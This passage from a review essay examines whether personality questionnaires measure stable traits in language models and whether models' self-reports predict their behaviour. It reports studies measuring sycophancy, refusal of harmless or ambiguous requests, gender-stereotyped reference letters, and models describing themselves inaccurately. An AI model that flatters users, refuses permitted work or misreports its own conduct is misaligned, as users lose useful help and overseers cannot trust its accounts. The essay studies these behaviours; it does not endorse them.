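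This does not contradict the 81 to 90 per cent, because the response equation gives each respondent a single number for a trait, the same for every item. Suppose one model consistently treats skiing as dangerous and surgery as safe, while another does the opposite, and both have the same average. Each has a stable pattern, but the equation has no term for it, so the pattern is counted as noise, which the calculation of the bias share leaves out. Kriegmair and Wulff measure this leftover part, and they can tell it from random noise because each model rated every word five times. Mischel and Shoda would count such a pattern in people as part of personality.

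Still, a pattern of word ratings isn't enough to establish a trait. To count as caution, a model's deviations would have to follow a pattern that cautious agents share, such as rating risky activities as more dangerous. Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that ratings of such a broad vocabulary reveal how a model would evaluate "virtually any situation", but they leave open whether the pattern persists when words appear in context, as they do in practice, and whether it predicts what a model does.

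### How far the respondents explain the conflict

The table lists what each study counted as a respondent.

| Study | Respondents | Where the differences between respondents come from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 per model: combinations of a biography and a layout | The biography and the prompt format | Coherent, human-like scores in larger post-trained models |
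| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model; also default models | The persona | No five-factor structure; default models agree with opposites |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs per model | Random sampling and temperature | No meaningful structure |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 default models | The model | Differences mostly due to response bias |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | The model | Few differences; four traits merge |
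| Kriegmair and Wulff | 10 default models, five ratings per word | The model | Stable differences on particular words |

Serapio-García's group and Meyer's both used the 300-item IPIP-NEO, in which 40 to 60 per cent of each scale's items are reverse-keyed. On such balanced scales, a habit of agreeing pushes alpha to zero or below, as it did across Meyer's 56 models. But in Serapio-García's study, alpha was in the 0.90s across the characters that Flan-PaLM 62B simulated. A habit of agreeing can't produce such high values, so the model must have responded to the content of the items and answered differently for different characters. The same inventory can therefore distinguish the characters a model plays but fail to distinguish the models themselves.

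Which result matters depends on how the score will be used. A researcher who wants a model to simulate a varied population needs the first kind of evidence. A safety tester who wants to know whether one model is more cautious than another needs the second kind, and the questionnaires have done badly on that. Meyer and colleagues chose default models because most people use models in that state, though they concede that what counts as an individual model remains an open question.

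Different respondents do not fully explain the conflicting results, however. Sühr's group used personas from Serapio-García's group, and both tested GPT-3.5, if not the same version. Yet Serapio-García's group found excellent reliability, while Sühr's found no usable factor structure. The studies differed in their models, inventories and number of respondents. They also used different statistical tests, and total scores on two inventories can correlate strongly even if the items within each do not group as they should. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer inventory may work better, or that the PaLM models are better at simulating a human population. Serapio-García and colleagues have made their models' answers public, so others can run the item-level factor analysis on them. That sample would have 1,250 respondents per model, compared with Sühr's 100, although they were based on only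 50 biographies.

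## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

Most of the evidence so far compares questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers. A safety tester instead wants to know whether a model that rates itself as cautious will also stop early in a betting game or ask before deleting a file. Several groups have tested this by measuring self-reports and behaviour in the same models.

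### Two traits and two methods

The reasoning behind Campbell and Fiske's requirements is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a score has three independent parts:

score = trait + method + noise

The method part is whatever a respondent brings to every questionnaire, or to every task, regardless of the trait. Let t be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait, and m the share that comes from the method. If the traits have nothing to do with each other, and neither do the methods, the correlation between two scores is the sum of the shares they have in common:

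- same trait, same method (two caution questionnaires): t + m
- same trait, different methods (a caution questionnaire and a caution task): t
- different traits, same method (a caution and a sociability questionnaire): m
- different traits, different methods: 0

The matrix below applies this to two invented cases. In each cell, the first number is for the case where the trait drives the scores (t = 0.50, m = 0.15), and the second is for the case where the method does (t = 0.10, m = 0.60). The diagonal shows the correlation between two versions of the same measure.

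| | Caution, questionnaire | Sociability, questionnaire | Caution, task | Sociability, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | 0.65 / 0.70 | | | |
| Sociability, questionnaire | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.70 | | |
| Caution, task | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0.70 | |
| Sociability, task | 0 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.70 |

The diagonal barely differs between the two cases, so comparing one caution questionnaire with another cannot show whether the trait or the method drives the scores. The correlation of 0.90 that Serapio-García and colleagues found between two inventories of the same trait comes from this kind of comparison. The cells off the diagonal distinguish the cases. If the trait drives the scores, the caution questionnaire correlates 0.50 with the caution task and 0.15 with the sociability questionnaire. If the method does, those correlations are 0.10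 and 0.60.

The arithmetic assumes that only the trait connects the questionnaire with the task. If the model's questionnaire answers are still in its context during the task, or if the questionnaire and the task use the same words, the correlation between the two scores rises for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### How well people's answers predict their behaviour

People's questionnaire scores also poorly predict what they do on a particular occasion. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite reviews in which correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, so a trait usually accounts for at most about 4 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. People's stated intentions to do a specific thing are better predictors, correlating at about 0.47 with whether they do it.

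A model whose caution score correlated 0.20 with its choices in one game would be as consistent as people are. A study needs nearly 200 respondents for a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and few studies of language models include more than about 20 models. A null result from so few models can't show that models are less consistent than people, but a strong correlation in the wrong direction would be informative.

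### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025, on the ICML 2026 programme), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues began by testing how training affects models' self-reports. They gave six base models and their post-trained versions the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (control over one's own impulses and goals). They collected 27 answers per item by running every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures three times.

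Post-trained models rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than base models did. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each score changes the odds that a model is post-trained. One standard deviation more openness multiplied those odds by about 4.4, and one standard deviation more neuroticism multiplied them by about 0.3. The paper treats the coefficients as distances between the two groups in standard deviations, which logistic regression doesn't provide. The answers of post-trained models also varied 40 per cent less on the Big Five and 45 per cent less on self-regulation. Their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people, while base models showed this pattern only in part.

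On questionnaire evidence alone, post-training seems to have given the models more coherent personalities. Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- Social bias: the model pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
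- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, half of them about invented things, states its confidence, and states it again on review. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy and another compares the two statements.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the score records whether it switches.

For each task, the researchers used human studies to predict which way each trait should push behaviour. About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Chance alone would make only about 5 per cent of links significant at the usual threshold, so the self-reports apparently carried some information about behaviour. However, the human meaning of the trait words didn't indicate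 the direction of a link. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters did best, with 82 per cent of its links in the predicted direction, and was the only model clearly above chance.

The design limits what these figures show about dispositions. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, so each analysis compared runs of the same model that differed only in system prompt, temperature and random sampling. The method therefore detects less when a model is more stable. A model that rated itself 4 for caution in every run and always turned over three cards would show no association, even if its caution were real.

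The persona experiment avoids this problem by deliberately producing large differences. The researchers told models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, or told them to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking, using three prompt styles for each persona. Self-reports closely followed the instructions. One standard deviation more self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by about 50, while one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Risk-taking didn't predict the self-regulated persona either. That persona also lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, and it raised self-reported conscientiousness more than it raised self-reported self-regulation.

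By the earlier test of sensitivity, the instruction mainly changed how the models answer questionnaires. The evidence for this is arguably weaker for agreeableness than for self-regulation. An agreeable person may disagree politely about a moral dilemma, so an agreeable persona need not be sycophantic, whereas the card game is supposed to measure restraint.

### Prejudice and moral advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (EACL 2026), Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treated each of 17 models as one respondent, as a safety tester would. They compared the models' answers to three established questionnaires with their responses to realistic user requests.

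| Construct | Example of a questionnaire item | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." | Reference letters for men and women, scored for gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | A statement that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder | Housing recommendations for Black and white users, scored by how prosperous the suggested neighbourhoods are |
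| Morality | "It can never be right to kill a human being." | Advice on everyday dilemmas, scored by another model for the moral values it supports |

Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's, but reversing the answer options changed many of the models' answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items after the reversal.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need protection) correlated 0.43 with respect for authority, and hostile sexism correlated −0.37 with concern for fairness. These correlations alone don't establish validity, because they link different constructs measured by one method, and a general tendency to give socially approved answers would also produce at least the first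 and the last.

Questionnaire scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that expressed less prejudice on the questionnaire tended to show more in their letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled letters for women with words such as "warm" and "generous". Jung and colleagues suggest this is because blunt questionnaire items trigger a model's safety training while ordinary letter requests don't, and because ticking a box is too different from writing freely.

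With 17 respondents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant by the usual two-sided test, so neither the expected correlations among questionnaires nor the weaker ones with behaviour are firmly established. The behavioural measures may also partly reflect what a model knows. In several model families, the larger models gave more unequal housing advice, perhaps partly because a small model that knows little about Chicago's neighbourhoods can't steer Black and white users to different ones, even if it is prejudiced. The negative correlations are a strong reason not to rely on a low sexism score when clearing a model to write references, but they don't establish that the questionnaire measures the opposite of sexism.

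### Agreeable characters who disobey

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the first experiment, 26 of 40 people went on to the end. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had a language model continue the story of the experiment for 100 simulated participants, and 75 of them went on to the end. Because the model's training data might have included Milgram's work, the researchers also wrote a new scenario about destructive obedience.

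*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) added personality by describing the participant, called "The Teacher", with adjectives for a trait at a chosen strength, a method that Serapio-García and colleagues had developed. The model then wrote what the Teacher did and judged at each step whether the Teacher had stopped. In an earlier study of people, Laurent Bègue and others (2015) found that more agreeable and more conscientious participants gave stronger shocks. But in the simulations, agreeable Teachers stopped sooner. The table shows the average shock level at which Teachers stopped, over about 50 runs per cell.

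| Model | No personality given | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

Conscientiousness made no significant difference. The researchers also used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers a second player part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. More agreeable characters accepted more unfair offers, as more agreeable people do, but more open characters accepted fewer, whereas more open people accept more.

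Zakazov and colleagues suggest that agreeableness acted as a stand-in for how good or evil the Teacher was. This fits the way the simulation works, because the model has to continue a story about a kind man ordered to hurt a stranger, and in most stories he refuses. Agreeable people in the real experiment tended to comply, which is surprising, and a model that draws on the ordinary meaning of "agreeable" would not reproduce that result.

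All three models changed in the same direction, so the persona had a systematic effect on behaviour. But the change did not fit the human nomological network, which predicts more obedience. The result also seems to conflict with Han and colleagues, whose personas barely affected behaviour, although one of their three prompting styles came from the same source. The two findings probably differ because the Milgram "behaviour" is a description of the character in the prompt, whereas changing one's mind about a dilemma or turning over fewer cards is further from the prompt's wording.

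### Items that announce their trait

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, offer an explanation for why models can be consistent on questionnaires but not elsewhere. It is easy to tell that an item such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" measures agreeableness. A model that recognizes the trait can answer every item about it consistently, even if it has no tendency to be forgiving.

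The researchers gave eight open models two questionnaires on personal values, such as benevolence and power, and two on the Big Five. To measure behaviour, they used 104 real questions that people had asked a chatbot, an online forum or an advice columnist, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how well each reply matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires, so the researchers knew which replies appeal to, say, agreeable people. They calculated the probability that a model would write each reply, rather than asking it to choose one, and ranked the values and traits by how probable the replies associated with them were.

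Two questionnaires on the same constructs produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. The questionnaires and the replies agreed much less, at 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits. In terms of the matrix, the agreement between the questionnaires came mostly from their shared method. The trait correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 and are unreliable, because a ranking of five items can change a lot by chance.

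Items on the same trait also produced similar results only on the questionnaires. The trait an item measured explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's answers to the Big Five Inventory, compared with 9 per cent for random labels. For the probabilities of the replies, trait labels explained no more of the variation than random ones.

To test their explanation, Song and colleagues first asked the models which construct each item measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect recognition, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on the questionnaires and 0.09 on the replies. The researchers then rewrote 84 items to hide the construct, changing "Is talkative", for instance, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation that the trait accounted for fell from 49 to 24 per cent on the Big Five Inventory and from 53 to 43 per cent on the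 values questionnaire, though the second drop was not quite significant. Finally, they compared base and post-trained versions of four models. Post-training raised the share on the original values items from 42 to 61 per cent but left it unchanged on the rewritten ones, which suggests that post-training teaches models to respond to recognizable values. They found no such pattern for the Big Five.

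The rewriting also changed what the items ask. A talkative person might deny that they keep talking long after everyone else has stopped, so some of the lost consistency may come from items that describe narrower or more extreme behaviour. The replies had little structure even in people. With human ratings in place of model probabilities, the values accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation, against 2 per cent by chance. This human signal is weak but real, and people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with. The models showed neither the signal nor the link between questionnaire answers and replies.

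Personas widened the gap between the models' questionnaire answers and their replies. When told to answer as, for example, an elderly or a left-wing person, seven models changed their questionnaire answers much as those groups differ in the European Social Survey. The average similarity was 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire but −0.03 for the replies, where 1 means a shift in the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Models can evidently describe what older people value more easily than they can write as older people would.

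Response bias doesn't explain these results, because a model that recognizes a trait will agree with forward-keyed items and disagree with reverse-keyed ones. Questionnaires written for models can have the same problem. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of behaviour.

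### High correlations and shared words

Some studies do report that test scores predict what models write. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, built the Core Sentiment Inventory to avoid asking models about themselves. The model links each of 5,000 common nouns and verbs, in English or Chinese, to "comedy" or "tragedy". Its optimism score is the share of words it consistently links to comedy, and its pessimism score is the share it consistently links to tragedy. In English, GPT-4o scored 0.48 for optimism and 0.27 for pessimism. Five of the six models tested gave more repeatable answers than they did on the Big Five Inventory, and the models rarely refused to choose.

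To check validity, the researchers gave each model sets of five words, varying how many of them that model had linked to tragedy, and asked it to write a story around each set. Another model rated how negative the stories were, with 600 stories per model. Stories with more tragedy-linked words were rated more negative, with a correlation above 0.85.

The correlation of 0.85 between a model's labels for words and the tone of its stories about those words is far higher than the correlations found between traits and behaviour in people. This is probably because the labels and stories share the same words. The inventory includes "bullying", which almost anyone would link to tragedy, and a story that has to contain bullying will probably be sad whoever writes it. The correlation holds for individual words, but an optimism score describes the model as a whole, so the appropriate test would be whether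 models with higher scores write happier stories from the same starting words. A useful control would be to choose the words for one model's stories using another model's labels. If the correlation stayed at 0.85, the labels would reflect what the words mean to everyone.

Some of the evidence is more directly relevant to the claim. Llama 3.1 70B linked 48 per cent of the Chinese words to tragedy but only 31 per cent of the English ones, while GPT-4o hardly differed between languages, and the researchers report that the tone of the stories followed the same pattern. But the Chinese and English lists contain different words, and six models are too few to test a general link. The standard prompt also names "comedy" first, so a habit of choosing the first option would count as optimism.

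Yibai Li, Xiaolin Lin and colleagues (2026), whose paper *AI Psychometrics* shares its title with an earlier one by Pellert's group, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations. It measures how useful and how easy to use people find the recommendations, and whether they intend to buy from Amazon again. Li and colleagues report convergent, discriminant and predictive validity for all four models, except that Llama 2 failed on convergence. Items for the same construct agreed more with one another than with items for the other constructs. Usefulness and ease of use together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in purchase intentions for GPT-4o, 37 per cent for Llama 3 and about 19 per cent for each of the two older models, compared with 60 per cent for 248 people.

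The test therefore "predicts" only answers to other questionnaire items. The way the researchers produced 500 respondents per model makes this worse. They chose one item at random, gave it a random answer from 1 to 7, and had the model answer the other items one by one with all earlier answers in view. Nearly all the differences between respondents come from that random start and the order of the items. Because the model keeps its text coherent, a respondent that starts with a 7 for "useful" tends to continue like a satisfied customer, and the scores correlate.

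The researchers present the study as a test of psychological reasoning, meaning whether models can reproduce how human attitudes fit together. Coherent continuation is relevant evidence for that, but the models match people only partly. Ease of use influenced people's intentions about three times as much as usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness mattered more in all four models. The researchers count this as agreement because every effect was positive and significant.

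### When the questionnaire leaves the conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether shared text explains such correlations. Instead of measuring broad traits, they used the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, what they believe others think of it, whether they feel able to do it and, above all, whether they intend to do it. One item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Eleven models answered such items and then performed tasks like those in the earlier study, either in the same conversation or in a new one without the answers. As before, the correlations were calculated across runs of each model, then averaged over models.

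| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Did behaviour in one setting match behaviour in the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the average over the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. Under the same conditions, the figure for Big Five scores was at most 0.07. This suggests that personality tests for models fail partly because broad traits are used to predict single acts.

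But for sycophancy, the whole correlation depended on the shared conversation. The self-reports were fairly similar in both settings (0.59), so the behaviour had changed. Each questionnaire described one of two opposite policies, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy they were asked to evaluate, so the questionnaire had worked as an instruction.

Social bias is the odd case, because models that declared a stronger intention to categorize without bias made more stereotyped pairings, even across separate conversations. The researchers count this as agreement with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show more of it. But human studies usually find a weak positive correlation between declared intention and unbiased behavior, so a strong negative one is poor evidence that models work like people. For a tester, the declared intention is stable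 but misleading.

Honesty is the best candidate for a real link between what models say about themselves and what they do, though the researchers call it provisional. The honesty task measures how a model states and revises its confidence, which is itself a kind of self-report, so the two methods are less separate than a questionnaire and a card game.

Within a single conversation, self-reports and behaviour looked about equally consistent for Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.75) and Qwen3 235B (0.72). Across separate conversations, the figure was 0.65 for Claude and −0.14 for Qwen. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across conversations. Adding 30 character descriptions made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the cases, but it did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

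## Traits derived from models' own behaviour

When a model's questionnaire score fails to predict its behaviour, the questions may be unsuitable. Psychologists developed the Big Five to describe how people differ, and models may differ from one another in other ways. Some researchers have therefore reversed the usual order by first looking for regularities in what models do and then naming them. Freiesleben would instead start from a human theory and revise it.

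### From behaviours to names

To derive traits from models' own behaviour, researchers first collect many records of behaviour without deciding which traits to look for. They keep the behaviours that each model repeats and that differ between models. They then run a factor analysis with the models as respondents and name the factors. Finally, they use the names to predict something they did not use to form or name the factors.

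Suppose that models which make backup copies also tend to ask before deleting files and to reread their instructions. A researcher might call the shared factor caution. But a cautious model should also decline to guess a drug dose, and careful file handling doesn't imply that it will. If models that score high on the factor guess doses as freely as the others, the researcher has found a habit of careful file handling and needs a narrower name. A researcher who chose the name first could easily have searched the records for whatever looked cautious and produced a list that reflected their own idea of caution.

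The result is still a nomological network in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, but its links come from data on models instead of a theory about people.

### Filtering the records of 80 models

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language agents that use tools such as a command line or a web browser. Each run leaves a trajectory, a record of the model's messages, visible reasoning and commands, along with the results. The researchers gathered 345,667 published trajectories from 21 benchmarks, which they sorted into 12 types of task, including software engineering, dialogue and scientific work.

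The researchers then discarded very short records, models outside the study and models that had worked on only one type of task. They also kept at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task type and harness (the program that connects a model to its tools). The findings come from the remaining 27,803 trajectories, 8 per cent of the collection, which cover 80 models in 50 harnesses.

Zhao and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps to describe what the agents did. It picked out up to three short quotations per step and assigned each to one of ten groups, such as planning, reasoning, executing or evaluating. The researchers used these labels to calculate 211 features, for example the share of moves that are planning, or how often a planning step follows an evaluating one. They calculated another 107 features to describe how the agents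 wrote, by removing code and file paths and running the remaining text through LIWC-22, which counts words in categories such as negations, polite words and "we".

A model can look like a keen planner because its harness demands a plan. For each feature, the researchers therefore estimated

value = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the task and harness effects. The equation includes the model effect because a harness used mostly by one model would otherwise absorb that model's habits. The subtraction assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If one harness makes some models plan more and others plan less, part of its influence stays in the scores.

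Each feature then had to pass three filters.

**Stability within a task.** The researchers took every combination of model and task type with at least five trajectories, split the trajectories at random into two halves, and averaged the feature in each half. They then correlated the two sets of averages across all the combinations. Because each half contains only half of the data, this correlation r is too low, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects it:

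stability = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the averaging formula from the discussion of Epstein's work, with k = 2. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the stability is 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.7. A correlation of 0.50 gives 0.67, which fails. The researchers averaged the result over ten random splits.

**Consistency across tasks.** Zhao and colleagues averaged a feature for each model on each type of task. For every pair of task types, they correlated these averages over the models that appear in both. They required the mean of these correlations to be at least 0.3, because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed that value. This standard is lenient, since the human figure mostly concerns single acts, whereas each model average covers several trajectories. They also included pairs of task types with as few as four models in common, and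 four models can produce almost any correlation by chance.

**Differences between models.** The last filter uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the remaining variation that lies between models:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

At the threshold of 0.10, nine tenths of the variation is between runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence about the model. Averaging 30 runs raises the reliability from 0.10 to 30 × 0.10 / (1 + 29 × 0.10) = 0.77.

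| Stage | Features left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 318 |
| After the stability filter (0.7 or more) | 179 |
| After the consistency filter (0.3 or more) | 118 |
| After the filter for differences between models (0.10 or more) | 79 |

Of the 107 language features, 48 (45 per cent) survived, compared with only 31 of the 211 action features (15 per cent). The use of "we" is among the strongest features that survived, with a consistency of 0.71 and an ICC of 0.49. In these records, word choice identifies a model more reliably than the order and mix of its actions.

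All three filters depend on differences between models, so the method can't detect a fault, such as flattery, that every model shows to the same degree.

### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues averaged each surviving feature over a model's trajectories and ran separate factor analyses for actions and language. They used parallel analysis, keeping a factor only if it explained more variation than the corresponding factor in tables of random numbers of the same size. Two action factors explained 78 per cent of the variation in the action features, and four language factors explained 71 per cent of that in the language features. The researchers named the factors afterwards.

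| Factor | What high-scoring models do | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | State the next move at almost every step and plan again after checking results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyse what they have just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Write full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
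| Responsible | Use "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrate their work with phrases such as "let me check" and "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Use "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most other models are near the average |

To check whether these factors depended on any one type of task, the researchers repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out a different type each time. They compared the factors using Tucker's congruence, which is 1 when two factors give the same relative weight to every feature. By convention, two factors with a congruence of 0.95 or more are considered the same. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, with congruences of at least 0.97. The absolutist factor's congruence fell to 0.61 without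 the software engineering tasks, and the factor had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks. Only six of the 12 repetitions produced exactly four language factors.

This is better evidence of consistency across contexts than any questionnaire has provided, because the contexts are different kinds of work. The evidence is strong for the traits "planful" and "deliberate" and weak for "absolutist".

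### What the names add

Zhao and colleagues next compared the factors with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. They matched planful and deliberate with conscientiousness, responsible with agreeableness, and energetic with extraversion. The strongest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12, between planful and conscientiousness. Energetic correlated 0.07 with extraversion, and responsible correlated −0.20 with agreeableness. None of the correlations between matched pairs was statistically significant. In people, self-reported traits correlate at about 0.30 with matching behaviour.

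The p-values imply that the comparison covered about 65 models. At that sample size, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.07 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes the human figure. The interval around −0.20 runs from about −0.42 to 0.05 and excludes it. Zhao and colleagues also don't explain how they collected the Big Five answers, so response bias may have hidden a weak link.

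The matches are questionable too. The responsible factor consists of words such as "we" and "please", and people can say "please" while refusing to cooperate. None of its features concerns keeping a commitment or admitting a mistake, which is what "responsible" usually means. Talkative has a similar problem, since it measures the form of sentences and not how much a model writes (Zhao et al.). Naming the factors last kept human theory out of the selection of features, but the names reintroduced it. If a researcher had called the responsible factor "collaborative wording", there would have been little reason to expect it to track agreeableness.

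The four language factors describe style by construction. The action factors may partly describe style too, because the annotating model could only label moves that appeared in the text. A model that plans without writing the plan down scores low on the planful factor. Almost all of OpenAI's models score below average on this factor, and OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of its commercial reasoning models. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, though, because GPT-4.1, which writes no separate reasoning before it answers, also scores more than one standard deviation below average.

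The labels are also in doubt. A person annotated 56 of the steps, and their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and −0.16 for evaluating. The person found moves involving memory in 13 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B found none. An annotator that makes the same mistakes throughout can still produce stable scores. The traits labelled planful and deliberate may therefore reflect some other consistent behaviour, such as a habit of announcing the next step.

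The planful factor correlates at 0.38 with task success, which played no part in naming the factors. This is some evidence that planful goes beyond wording. But planful also correlates with release date (0.42), and newer models tend to be better at the tasks for many other reasons. Comparing models of similar age and ability would show whether planfulness matters independently. Release date is also a likely confound for the responsible factor, which correlates at −0.31 with success and −0.68 with release date. It is more likely that older, weaker agents wrote more politely than that politeness made agents fail.

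### Asking models about behaviour that models have

Juan Manuel Contreras, who wrote *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether self-reports predict behaviour better when the questions concern things researchers have observed models doing, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. The study derives its constructs from models' answers to these questions, not from records of their actions.

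Contreras began with 12 candidate dimensions and wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios for each, 300 items in all. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half of the statements were reverse-keyed. Contreras avoided verbs of feeling and words such as "always", and used the 12 dimensions only to help write the items. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

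A factor analysis of the 240 statements, using the first 15 runs, produced five factors and kept 100 of the statements. The factors grouped statements from different original dimensions, and none correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple tests. The other 15 runs gave nearly the same factors, with congruences of 0.957 or higher, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each scale.

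To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five responses to each from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table compares these ratings with the self-reports. Reliability here is how closely two random halves of the human ratings agree about the models, after the Spearman-Brown correction.

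| Factor | High-scoring models say that they | Self-report and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Stay within the request and withhold judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Are original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
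| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

The average correlation of 0.09 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Poor ratings don't explain the low correlation, because people and model judges agreed far better with each other. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, where raters could tell which models were more guarded but the models' own descriptions didn't match. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above.

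Verbosity is a partial exception. Noise in the ratings caps any correlation with them at roughly the square root of their reliability. For verbosity the cap is √0.31 = 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71 per cent of the maximum, though its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), and somewhat more with how often it offered further help (0.35). If the link is real, the self-reports reflected a habit of adding extras rather than the length of the answers.

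These results show that borrowed vocabulary can't be the only cause of the gaps that other researchers found with human inventories. If it were, a model that can't say how agreeable it is should still be able to say whether it adds unrequested background or refuses ambiguous requests, because those items name the behaviour that the raters look for. The correlations should then have risen towards their limits of 0.55 to 0.78, but on average they stayed near zero. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

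Vocabulary may still contribute, and Contreras does not claim that the new items predict behaviour better than human inventories do. The question format may also matter. Statements and multiple-choice scenarios that covered the same dimension ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's account of itself therefore changed with the type of question. The behavioural sample had only four requests per factor, so it may also have missed habits that appear in longer use.

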